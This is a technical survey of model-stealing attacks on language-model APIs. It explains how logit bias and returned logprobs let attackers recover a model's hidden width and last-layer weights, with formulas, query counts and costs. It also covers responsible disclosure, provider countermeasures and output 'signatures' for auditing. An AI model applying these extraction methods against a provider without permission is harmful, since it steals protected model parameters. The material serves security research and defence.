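Their main method uses the most likely token as a reference, R. The attacker adds a bias B to another token, i, large enough to bring it into the reported list. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after this change, the API reports

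y_R = z_R − ln S
y_i = z_i + B − ln S

where z are the original logits and y the reported logprobs. The attacker does not know S, but it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the example, a bias of 10 on "green" changes the logits to 5, 11 and 3. The API reports a logprob of −6.003 for "red" and −0.003 for "green". The formula gives −6.003 + 0.003 + 10 = 4, which is the true gap. (Carlini and colleagues' paper prints the formula with −B, which would give −16.)

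If the API returns k logprobs, the attacker can bias k − 1 tokens at once and leave the last place for the reference token. Reading the logits of all v tokens in the vocabulary therefore takes v/(k − 1) queries. For 100,000 tokens and k = 5, that is 25,000 queries per prompt, about a hundredth as many as the binary search needs.

In theory, the attacker can do without the reference and learn k logits per query. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, shows this first for a single token. If p′ is the token's probability after the bias, its original probability is

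p = e^(−B) p′ / (1 − p′ + e^(−B) p′)

The formula depends on 1 − p′, so it can fail when p′ is very close to 1. With a bias of 10 on "green", p′ is 0.9972 and the formula correctly gives 0.016. With a bias of 100, p′ differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻⁴², so an API using ordinary arithmetic would report a logprob of exactly zero, and the original probability could not be recovered. The reference method still works at that bias, because the two logprobs would be −96 and 0, and −96 − 0 + 100 = 4.

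Finlayson also describes a variant for an attacker who wants only the most likely tokens. It applies negative biases to the tokens already seen, so that the next most likely ones replace them in the list.

### Lowering the price

Most APIs charge by the token, and even the shortest query needs one token of prompt and one of output. Each gpt-3.5-turbo request included about seven more, so reading four logits used nine tokens, or 2.25 per logit.

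Carlini and colleagues reduced this by making the model write the same token repeatedly. They gave that token the largest bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then always chose the first token, while the API reported the other four at every position. Each position follows different text, so it counts as a new prompt. With 100 repetitions, the seven extra tokens are spread over 400 logits, and the average falls to 0.27 tokens per logit.

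An attacker who wants only the width, h, can also skip most of the vocabulary, since the logits of slightly more than h tokens are enough to reveal the rank. For a width of 4,096, the attacker might use 4,100 tokens and 4,100 prompts, which takes about 4.2 million queries at four logits per query. Reading a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for the same prompts would take about 103 million queries. An attacker needs the whole vocabulary to steal the last layer, because each token has its own row in the output matrix.

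### APIs that return less

Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for more restrictive APIs. In one, the API returns only the top token's logprob, and the only biases it accepts are 0 and −1. Neither can bring an unlikely token to the top. But lowering one token's logit makes all the others slightly more likely, including the top one, and the size of the change depends on the probability of the token that was lowered:

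p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Here y and y′ are the top token's logprobs before and after the change. In the example, a bias of −1 on "green" raises the logprob of "red" from −0.1429 to −0.1328. The formula correctly gives a probability of about 0.016 for "green", although the API never reported a score for it. The method is imprecise for rare tokens because lowering a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top logprob by less than one part in a million.

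If the API returns no logprobs, the attacker can improve on the binary search by biasing up to 300 tokens at once. Suppose the API returns "green" when the attacker adds a bias of 5 to "green" and 1 to "blue". The attacker learns that green's logit plus 5 is at least as large as blue's logit plus 1, and at least as large as the logit of "red", which has no bias. One answer thus gives an inequality for every other token in the query.

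The attacker keeps a range of possible values for each logit and uses the inequalities to narrow it. The simplest version sets each token's bias using the midpoint of its range. The API then returns the tokens with the widest ranges most often, so its answers reveal little about the others. A better version chooses the biases so that every token has a similar chance of being returned.

The table gives the results of Carlini and colleagues' tests. Each extra bit of precision halves the error.

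| API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Token only | Many tokens, midpoint biases | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Token only | Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

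The method without a reference should have needed only 0.2 queries per logit, but the researchers had to repeat queries with different biases because of rounding problems. The best method without logprobs was more precise than two of the methods that used them, but it needed about 15 times as many queries as the reference method, or 370,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

There is little room to reduce that number. An answer that names one of about 300 tokens carries at most about 8 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues use this limit to calculate that their best method is within a factor of two of the minimum, assuming the logits are independent and evenly spread over their range.

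### APIs whose answers vary

These methods combine the answers to many queries, so they assume the model's logits stay the same between queries. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could give different logprobs for identical requests, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* likewise describes the logprobs of language models as usually non-deterministic. An attacker who combines scores from different copies may get a list that doesn't match the output of any copy.

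Finlayson and colleagues solve this by leaving two tokens unbiased instead of one. Biasing other tokens lowers the logprobs of both by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant for any one copy but differs slightly between copies. In the example, the gap between "red" and "blue" is 2 whatever the bias on "green". If the gap is 2.01 in some answers, the attacker knows they came from another copy and can keep them separate.

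The second unbiased token takes another place in the top five, leaving three for new tokens. The attacker must also collect enough answers from a single copy. With n copies, a full output takes about nv/(k − 2) queries on average, or 133,000 for four copies and a vocabulary of 100,000. For a model with a width of 4,096, at prices like those of gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough full outputs to determine the output subspace would cost $2,724, compared with $512 if the answers did not vary.

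### A shortcut once the subspace is known

An attacker who knows the output subspace can get further outputs with far fewer queries. In the four-token model with a width of 2, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's logit is always −2 times C's. Suppose the attacker reads logprobs of −0.362, −3.362 and −1.362 for A, B and C on a new prompt.

Subtracting the first two logprobs from the third gives 2.362, the constant that the softmax removed. Adding it back to each logprob gives logits of 2, −1 and 1. The logit of D must then be −2 and its logprob −4.362, so the attacker learns both without querying D.

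Finlayson and colleagues do the same for real models by writing each new output as a combination of h full outputs they have already collected. About h known values from the new output are enough to solve for the coefficients, which then give the values for the rest of the vocabulary. For a model of width h = 4,096, they estimate this takes about 800 queries per output, compared with 20,000 or more without the shortcut.

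The shortcut does not reduce the cost of the first 4,096 outputs, so it cannot help an attacker find the subspace. But one person could find the subspace and publish it for everyone else. The shortcut is most useful for attacks that need many full outputs, such as recovering hidden prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) assumes an attacker who can see the logprobs of only as many tokens as the model's width.

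### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024, using the reference method with repeated tokens. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding width | Cost of stealing last layer | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
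| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | – |

The researchers stole the last layer only from ada and babbage. One passage in the paper reports that the attack on the layer worked for all five models, but the results table lists it as deliberately not implemented for the other three, to keep their weights secure. The errors for ada and babbage are about the same as those for the two GPT-2 models, and were measured in the same way as for the open models.

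Finding ada's width took fewer than 2 million queries, while stealing its last layer took up to 20 million. The widths of ada and babbage also support the sizes that Leo Gao had inferred from benchmark scores in 2021, because the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper have widths of 1,024 and 2,048.

The normalisation test that had worked on open models also showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues could not run the test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the logprobs from those models for security reasons.

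According to the paper, these were the first precise facts anyone had extracted from a commercial transformer through its API. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. The low price matters more for secrecy, since a company gains little by withholding its model's width if a customer can measure it for a few hundred dollars.

### The disputed width of gpt-3.5-turbo

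Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, but Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs between 1 and 19 February 2024, using their method for APIs whose answers vary. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

They treated this as an upper limit and guessed that the true width was 4,096, the largest power of two below the measured range, because developers have traditionally chosen powers of two. Corrupted outputs could explain the difference, because 504 of them would make a model with a width of 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600.

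The inference is weak. OpenAI does not always choose powers of two, as the width of babbage-002 shows, and the LLaMA family includes models with widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The figure of 504 is the number of errors needed to make the guess fit, not a count of errors the researchers found. It would mean that about one output in twelve was corrupted, which is possible with an API whose answers vary, but nothing in the paper shows that it happened.

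*Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes 4,608 (9 × 512) instead. This number fits the measurement better than 4,096 because it falls within the measured range, so it does not require assuming that hundreds of outputs were corrupted. The post argues that 4,608 would suit Nvidia's A100 chips, which have 108 processing units, because both numbers are divisible by 9. This hardware argument is also indirect, and the post gives "around even odds" that 4,608 is correct.

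No confirmed figure for GPT-3.5's width appears to have been published since. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues later found that the model uses 32-bit logits, but this does not determine its width. They identified the number format by searching for a value of the softmax constant that would turn the logprobs back into numbers that a given format can represent.

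The withheld result for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would be better evidence, although OpenAI could have changed the width between versions. Until someone publishes a confirmed number, the measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

Finlayson and colleagues also used their guess of gpt-3.5-turbo's width to estimate its size. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought the model likely used a similar number for each token. According to the LessWrong post, 7 billion is also roughly consistent with a width of 4,608. If the model is a mixture of experts, its total parameter count could be several times higher, and the width doesn't show how many experts it has.

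### Permission and disclosure

Carlini and colleagues say they first thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. They also told several services that were not vulnerable to this attack, in case a variant worked on them. Anthropic's API was safe because it had never offered a logit bias.

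The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. One author worked at OpenAI. The attack also applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but the paper reports no results for either because the five models in the table were the only commercial ones the researchers had advance permission for.

The researchers waited for the standard 90-day disclosure period before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers argue that publishing was justified because malicious attackers could have found such a simple weakness on their own, and point out that Finlayson and colleagues had discovered it independently.

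Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, did not think their findings required any change to the APIs, because knowing the width does not let a competitor copy the model or improve its own. They preferred to regard the leak as a feature, since customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed its model without telling them.

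## What providers changed, and what each defence costs, 2024 to 2026

Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google both limited queries that combine a logit bias with a request for logprobs, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible.

### The change of March 2024

OpenAI still accepted both options in one request, but the bias no longer affected the logprobs. In the earlier example, "red", "blue" and "green" have logits of 5, 3 and 1. Before the change, a bias of 10 on "green" made the API return "green" and report biased logprobs of −0.003 for "green" and −6.003 for "red". After the change, the API still returned "green", but it reported the logprobs from before the bias, starting with −0.143 for "red" and −2.143 for "blue". With a real vocabulary, an unlikely token would not appear in this list, so its score would stay hidden.

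This protects the model only if the API also hides the logprob of any token that the customer has forced. Otherwise, one query with a large bias on "green" would return "green" and its true logprob.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced the change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that logprobs were added to its chat API on 15 December 2023, the month the researchers reported the attack, but its two entries for March 2024 are about a different API. One customer dated the change to 3 March in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. This customer had been putting a bias of 100 on a few chosen tokens so that the API would report scores for those alone, and asked for a workaround. Someone replying in another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, blamed researchers who had used the biased logprobs to work out model parameters.

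### What the APIs return in 2026

OpenAI still offers both options, but not on every model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* contains developers' reports of tests from 2026. The original GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs, with a message that reasoning models do not support them. GPT-5.1 returned the top five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a logprob for the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The server errors look more like faults than a policy, since OpenAI has a separate message for requests it does not allow.

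Google has been less consistent. At one point it capped daily logprob requests, and a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the cap after three calls. In July 2025, Dong announced that Google had officially introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service. Google later withdrew them from newer models. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until the day of the post. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told on Google's forum that it was intended and that logprobs were "no longer returned for 3.X models". Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether it was related to extraction.

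Anthropic had no logit bias to withdraw in 2024, because it had never offered one.

Hosts of open-weight models often provide everything the 2024 attack needs. The Weights & Biases API documentation lists both logit bias and top logprobs, and Fedzechkina and colleagues note that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, can return any number of logprobs. This matters for a company that uses the same software to serve a private model, but hardly matters for a public model, since anyone can download its weights and read off the width.

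Commercial APIs usually return at most 20 logprobs, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), and an attacker who cannot set a logit bias cannot choose which 20. The rank calculation needs the logits of the same few thousand tokens for every prompt, but the top 20 change from one prompt to the next. Ellis and colleagues' 2026 attack gets around this but costs far more.

### Whether hiding logprobs is enough

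Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding requests that use both bias and logprobs, and estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when both are available. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2023 when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option called echo, a combination that had let them see the scores of tokens in their own prompts.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that hiding logprobs is insufficient in theory, because an attacker can recover them using logit bias alone. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes how this could still work on OpenAI's API in 2025. The attacker uses binary search to find the gap between a token's logprob and the top token's, then subtracts that gap from the top token's original logprob. For example, if the top token's logprob is −0.143 and the gap for "green" is 4, the logprob of "green"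 is −0.143 − 4 = −4.143.

Only the cost of the attack then protects the model, and that cost is modest. With the best method that uses only the returned tokens, finding a width of 4,096 takes about 62 million queries instead of 4.2 million. Finlayson and colleagues' estimates for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo work out at about $5 per million queries, so the price would rise from $21 to about $310. The delay may deter an attacker more, because at 100 queries a second the search would take a week instead of half a day.

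Finlayson and colleagues say their shortcut for a known output subspace also works without logprobs. At the same prices, finding the subspace from tokens alone would cost about $7,600, compared with $512 when the API returns biased logprobs. Each new output would then take about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000 and cost 8 cents instead of $1.85. As they argue, this undermines a defence based on cost, but only for attacks that need many full outputs. A published subspace also becomes useless once the provider replaces the last layer.

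Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, carried out the whole attack using only returned tokens. Their target was a tiny language model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64. They found the width and recovered the last layer, up to the usual unknown matrix, with an error of a few parts per million. This took 96 prompts and about 1.4 million returned tokens.

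They also recovered the constant that softmax removes, which is impossible in exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and in the usual 32-bit format the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Take two models, one with logits of 30 and 28 and the other with 29.875 and 27.875. Their probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 2 to the first logit and about 4.0000014 to the second:

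- In the first model, both sums are at or just above 32, where neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000038 apart. The tiny excess disappears in rounding, and the two tokens tie.
- In the second model, both sums are just below 32, where the gaps are half as wide. The excess survives, and the second token wins.

If the software breaks ties by choosing the first token, the two models return different tokens. In tests on a small Qwen model served through vLLM and two similar programs, a procedure based on this effect recovered the exact logits of two tokens for each of 384 combinations of prompt and program, using 119 queries on average.

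Adding a constant to every logit does not affect the probabilities, so an attacker gains little from learning the constant. A provider can hide it with little computation by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 observed differences between models whose logits differed only by a constant. It changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, but changed about 12% of its choices under biases set extremely close to the point where the choice switches from one token to another. An attacker can still recover the gaps between logits, and can use them to find the model's width.

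Coarser biases might help more. OpenAI declares logit biases as whole numbers in its Python reference. If the API enforces this, a search on one token can find its logit gap from the top token only to within 1, and Chen and Gong's tiny steps are impossible.

### Restricting the logit bias

According to both 2024 papers, removing the logit bias option would work as a defence. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use the option to block unwanted words and keep answers within a required format, and researchers have used it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

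Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits. In the example, a temperature of 4 raises the probability of "green" from 1.6% to 18.6%. An attacker could estimate the raised probability by counting answers, then work backwards to the original logits. This would take many more queries with a real vocabulary, which has far more tokens to count.

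A milder option is to replace the bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. Customers could still ban words but not favour them. Carlini and colleagues say this would prevent their attack, but that depends on how the API calculates its logprobs. If it does so after removing the banned tokens, banning one makes the top token slightly more likely, and the banned token's original probability is

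p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

where y and y′ are the top token's logprobs before and after the ban. Banning "green" moves the logprob of "red" from −0.1429 to −0.1269, which gives the correct probability of 1.6%. This is the same trick as their attack with biases of 0 and −1. A provider that offers a block-list therefore has to report the original logprobs, as OpenAI now does with the bias, or none at all.

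Another proposal limits biased queries per prompt. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 800 queries allows 4,000 logits, too few to reveal a width of 4,096. The same limit would not hide a width of 2,048, and a provider that set the limit just below its own model's width would reveal that width. Attackers could also spread their queries over many accounts. To stop them, the provider would have to keep a shared record of every customer's prompts, which Carlini and colleagues consider a serious privacy risk. They also mention query detection, which attackers can often evade.

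### Adding noise to the logits

Adding noise to the logits can hide the pattern in them, but it also makes the model's answers worse. In a preliminary test on GPT-2, ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues added random noise to logits they had already collected, with standard deviations from about 0.0001 to 1, and extracted the last layer again. The plotted errors lie on a scale from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, but they are not comparable with the earlier errors in W because the researchers first rescaled each matrix to a length of 1. The test did not measure how much the noise would harm the models' text.

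Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, measured both sides on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. Several simple kinds of noise failed:

- **Fresh noise for each query.** An attacker can repeat each prompt and average the answers. About 40 repetitions were enough to weaken the defence.
- **The same noise for every prompt.** This shifts all the outputs together and adds at most one dimension.
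- **Noise that depends on the last few tokens.** An attacker can end every prompt with the same tokens and so get the same noise each time.
- **A random multiplier.** Multiplying a prompt's logits by a random factor between 1 and 11 made the answers much worse but left the width visible. A multiple of a vector lies in the same subspace as the vector.
- **Sorted noise.** To avoid changing which tokens the model prefers, the researchers sorted random numbers into the same order as the logits. The sorted numbers alone, without the logits, revealed the width.

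The last result also matters for block-lists. An attacker who could ban any number of tokens could learn the full ranking without seeing any scores, by repeatedly banning the top token. That ranking might be enough to find the width. A limit of 300 banned tokens would keep most of the ranking hidden.

Boyle and colleagues calculate the noise from the model's hidden vector with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging does not remove it, but different prompts get unrelated noise. In their preferred version, they first multiply the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and apply the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which preserves their order. The table gives some of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, so lower is better. The last two columns give the share of the 50 most likely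 tokens that stayed the same and whether the defence withstood the researchers' attacks.

| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Top 50 kept | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 100% | No |
| Add 1 to a quarter of tokens | 54.6% | 3.73 | 81% | Yes |
| Add 3 to a tenth of tokens | 44.8% | 6.43 | 51% | Yes |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | 85% | Yes |
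| Softplus only | 57.8% | 3.26 | 100% | No |
| Softplus, then add 1 to a quarter | 56.7% | 3.35 | 92% | No |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.37 | 94% | Yes |

Softplus alone fails because an attacker can reverse it. Adding a constant afterwards still leaves enough of a pattern to allow partial recovery, and in one test the researchers estimated the width at about 3,600. None of their attacks worked on the last version, which lowers the MMLU score by only about one percentage point.

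These quality measures understate how much the defence distorts the model's probabilities. Softplus turns a token's exponential from eˣ into 1 + eˣ, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 it adds 32,000 to the sum of the exponentials, nearly all of it for unlikely tokens. This does not affect MMLU scores, which depend on which answer ranks first. It hardly affects the perplexity test either, because the researchers generated the text at a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses unlikely tokens. But their own figures show that the defence moved about half of the total probability from some tokens to others, compared with 14% for random noise without softplus. A customer using logprobs to measure confidence would get badly distorted values.

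Its security is also uncertain. The defence is meant to preserve most of the ranking, and the experiment with sorted noise suggests that a ranking can reveal the width. Calculating the noise from the hidden vector is another weakness when a service runs copies of a model on different hardware. Tiny differences in the vector would produce completely different noise, so an attacker could average it out across the copies. Boyle and colleagues mention calculating the noise from the full prompt instead, which would avoid this problem. So far, the only evidence that the defence works comes from attacks by its designers.

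### Changing the last layer

Carlini and colleagues also suggest making a finished model look wider than it is. The provider adds extra columns to the output matrix, perpendicular to the existing ones, and extends each hidden vector with random numbers to match. The extra columns must be small enough not to affect the answers noticeably but large enough to look real. In a test, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of its true width of 768.

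This does customers little harm, but it can only make the width look larger than it is. If the random numbers are new each time, averaging the answers to repeated queries should also expose the false dimensions. Averaging 100 answers would make their singular values about ten times smaller, while the real ones stayed the same. Calculating the numbers from the prompt with a secret key, as in Boyle and colleagues' defence, would prevent this.

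The most thorough defence is a model whose outputs span the whole logit space. One way to build it, described by Carlini and colleagues, is to split the last layer in two with a non-linear step between. The first part expands the hidden vector until it is longer than the vocabulary, and the second turns it into logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the second part alone would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary last layer with a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues average several softmaxes, which also raises the rank of the outputs but slows training.

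Finlayson and colleagues point instead to existing designs without the bottleneck, including models that read and write bytes rather than tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, far fewer than the width of a typical language model, so the outputs cannot reveal the width. The provider would have to train a new model, which makes this the most expensive defence they consider, but they say it would also fix other problems caused by large vocabularies.

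## The output subspace as a model's signature, 2024 to 2026

Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that two different models almost never share an output subspace, so the subspace identifies a model like a signature. An auditor who has collected a model's subspace can test whether a list of logits came from that model, without knowing the prompt. A provider that closes the logit leak also removes this way of checking which model it serves.

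### Testing an output against a known subspace

The auditor uses a least-squares fit to test whether a new output came from a known model. The auditor puts h linearly independent outputs of the known model in the columns of a matrix L, where h is the model's width, and finds the vector x that brings Lx as close as possible to the new output. The remaining distance, called the residual, is zero apart from rounding error if the output came from the same model, and larger otherwise.

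Every output of the four-token model has the form (a, b, a + b, −2(a + b)). The list (2.3, −0.7, 0.5, −2.1) does not fit this form, because its third number should be 1.6. The nearest list the model could produce is (2, −1, 1, −2), which is 0.66 away, so the original list must have come from another model.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M, whose developers published checkpoints from many points in training. They compared an output from the step-120,000 checkpoint with the subspaces of that checkpoint, other checkpoints and other Pythia models. The output fit only the subspace of the checkpoint that produced it, and the residual was high even for the checkpoints saved just before and after.

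One suggested use of the test is to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. The company could not evade the test by adding a secret prompt, because a prompt does not affect the subspace. Slight fine-tuning would work, because it shifts the subspace enough that the outputs no longer fit the original. A match is therefore strong evidence that two models are the same, but a mismatch does not show that they are unrelated.

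### What a change in the outputs implies

An auditor who repeats the measurement can also learn something about how a provider has updated its model. Finlayson and colleagues offer the following guide, whose last column shows how much of it they tested.

| What changed | Likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No update | Proposed |
| Logits, but not the subspace | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone | Proposed |
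| Subspace, by a low-rank amount | Low-rank update (LoRA) | Proposed, with no efficient method |
| Subspace | Full fine-tuning | Supported by the Pythia test |

The second row follows from the equation Q = WH, since a new prompt changes the hidden vectors in H but not the output matrix W. The first row is harder to apply than it looks, because an API's logprobs can vary between identical requests even when nothing has changed.

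LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to a layer's weights. If a developer adds a rank-8 matrix to the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096, the old and new output subspaces still share at least 4,088 dimensions. Outputs from before and after the update would have a combined rank of at most 4,104, compared with 8,192 for two unrelated models. But developers often apply LoRA only to the attention layers, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does in its experiments. The output subspace then stays the same, so the update looks like a new hidden prompt.

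### Why the outputs lie on an ellipse

Anyone who has extracted the subspace can forge this signature by writing new lists of logits that lie in it, such as (0.5, 0.5, 1, −2) for the four-token model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) proposes a stricter test, based on the ellipsoid that Carlini and colleagues described in 2024. The paper calls it an ellipse, whatever its number of dimensions.

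The ellipse arises because nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which then stretches the resulting sphere of vectors. Suppose the four-token model scales its hidden vectors to a length of 1. Its first two logits equal the two entries of the hidden vector, so they must satisfy

z_A² + z_B² = 1

The logits for prompt 1, (1, 0, 1, −2), pass this test. The forged list gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and fails, although it lies in the right plane.

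The ellipse also contains more information about the model's parameters than the subspace does. The last layers of a typical model compute W(γ ⊙ x + β), where x is the normalised vector, γ multiplies each of its entries by a learned number, and β adds another. The same calculation can be written as

P(UΣVᵀx + b)

Vᵀ first rotates the sphere, then Σ stretches it along its axes, U rotates the result, b moves its centre, and P places it in the space of logits. The subspace reveals only P, while the ellipse also reveals Σ, U and b. The ellipse does not reveal V because rotating a sphere does not change it.

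To test the signature, the researchers used Olmo 2 7B, an earlier Olmo 2 7B checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They moved each model's outputs into the subspaces of the others, in effect forging the linear signature, and then measured how far the outputs lay from each model's ellipse. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. This held even for the two versions of Olmo.

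### The cost of extracting the ellipse

To forge this signature, an attacker first finds the width h and the output subspace in the usual way. The attacker then needs only h numbers from each output, because the subspace determines the rest. The next step is to fit an ellipse to many of these shortened outputs and split the matrix that describes it into a stretch and a rotation.

For a model of width 4,096, an attacker needs about 8.4 million outputs, one for each unknown coefficient of the ellipse. Each output must include the logits of about 4,096 tokens. At four logits per query, that is about 8.6 billion queries, roughly 2,000 times as many as finding the width takes. The number of outputs grows with the square of the width, and the number of queries with its cube. The price grows slightly faster than the number of queries, in proportion to h³ log h for width h, because the attacker runs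 out of one-token prompts and has to pay for longer ones.

Finlayson and colleagues carried out the extraction on a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. Normalisation layers add a tiny constant to the number they divide by, to avoid dividing by zero. This leaves the hidden vectors slightly too short, so the outputs fall just inside the ellipse, and a general fitting method can return a surface that is not an ellipse. The researchers used a method that can return only ellipses. It recovered the stretch, rotation and centre closely, but slightly underestimated the stretch. The shortfall in vector length is smaller in larger models. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors were within about 0.002% of full length.

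The table gives their estimates for larger models, using OpenAI's prices in September 2025. For Llama 3 70B, they assumed the price of gpt-4-turbo.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of queries | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million | 16,167 years |

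The fitting times are much less certain than the query costs. The researchers timed their program on 64 processors for widths up to 256 and extrapolated, assuming that the time grows with the sixth power of the width. They warn against taking the results literally. Even on that assumption, their estimate of four years for babbage-002 looks too high. Scaling down their estimate of 254 years for a Llama model with a width of 4,096 gives less than nine months for babbage-002's width of 1,536, and about four years for a width of 2,048.

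A well-funded attacker could also use far more than 64 processors, though memory would be a problem. For a width of 4,096, the calculation needs a matrix of about 70 trillion entries, or roughly 560 terabytes. So an attacker may be able to recover the ellipse of a small commercial model, but known methods can't recover that of a large one.

Nobody has proved that a forger needs to find the ellipse, and the researchers say they cannot rule out a shortcut. A trivial shortcut works for models that add no fixed vector after normalising, such as Llama. Their ellipses are centred on the origin, so centring a genuine output and then reversing the sign of every number gives another point on the ellipse. This makes the least likely token the most likely, so it would be no use for faking a sensible answer.

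### The ellipse as a secret key

Checking a point against a known ellipse is quick, but finding an unknown ellipse is very slow. The paper compares this to a message authentication code, which lets two people who share a secret key check that a message came from one of them. It describes a hypothetical law requiring AI companies to give their models' ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the model's ellipse.

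The third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone who has the ellipse can also forge outputs. Each signature also covers only one token. A forger could splice together genuine outputs from many prompts so that their top tokens spelled out a text the model never wrote. The paper suggests keeping a database of every output, or using the logprobs to reconstruct the text before each token and checking that the reconstructions are consistent with each other.

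The user would need logprobs for at least as many tokens as the model's width. A constant temperature only changes the size of the ellipse, so an auditor could allow for it. Retraining the last layer replaces the signature.

### Signatures from rankings alone

A model can be identified even without its probabilities, from the orders in which it can rank its tokens. The four-token model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders. For example, it can never rank its tokens A, B, C, D. C's logit is the sum of A's and B's, so A's and B's logits can both be higher than C's only if both are negative. C's logit is then negative too, which makes D's positive and puts D first.

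A model with a large vocabulary can produce only a tiny share of all possible token rankings. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) test whether any hidden vector could produce a given ranking with a known output matrix. They took 100 rankings from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of them.

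The paper also proves that finding an output matrix that allows a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP. But "unforgeable" is a strong word for this, because the proof concerns the hardest cases and the difficulty of typical ones is unknown. The proof also covers only copying the whole signature, and the paper leaves open whether someone could fake a single ranking. In a small practical test, fitting a new matrix to more than 50 rankings usually failed. When fitting succeeded with 48 rankings, the new matrix allowed none of 2,000 others from the original.

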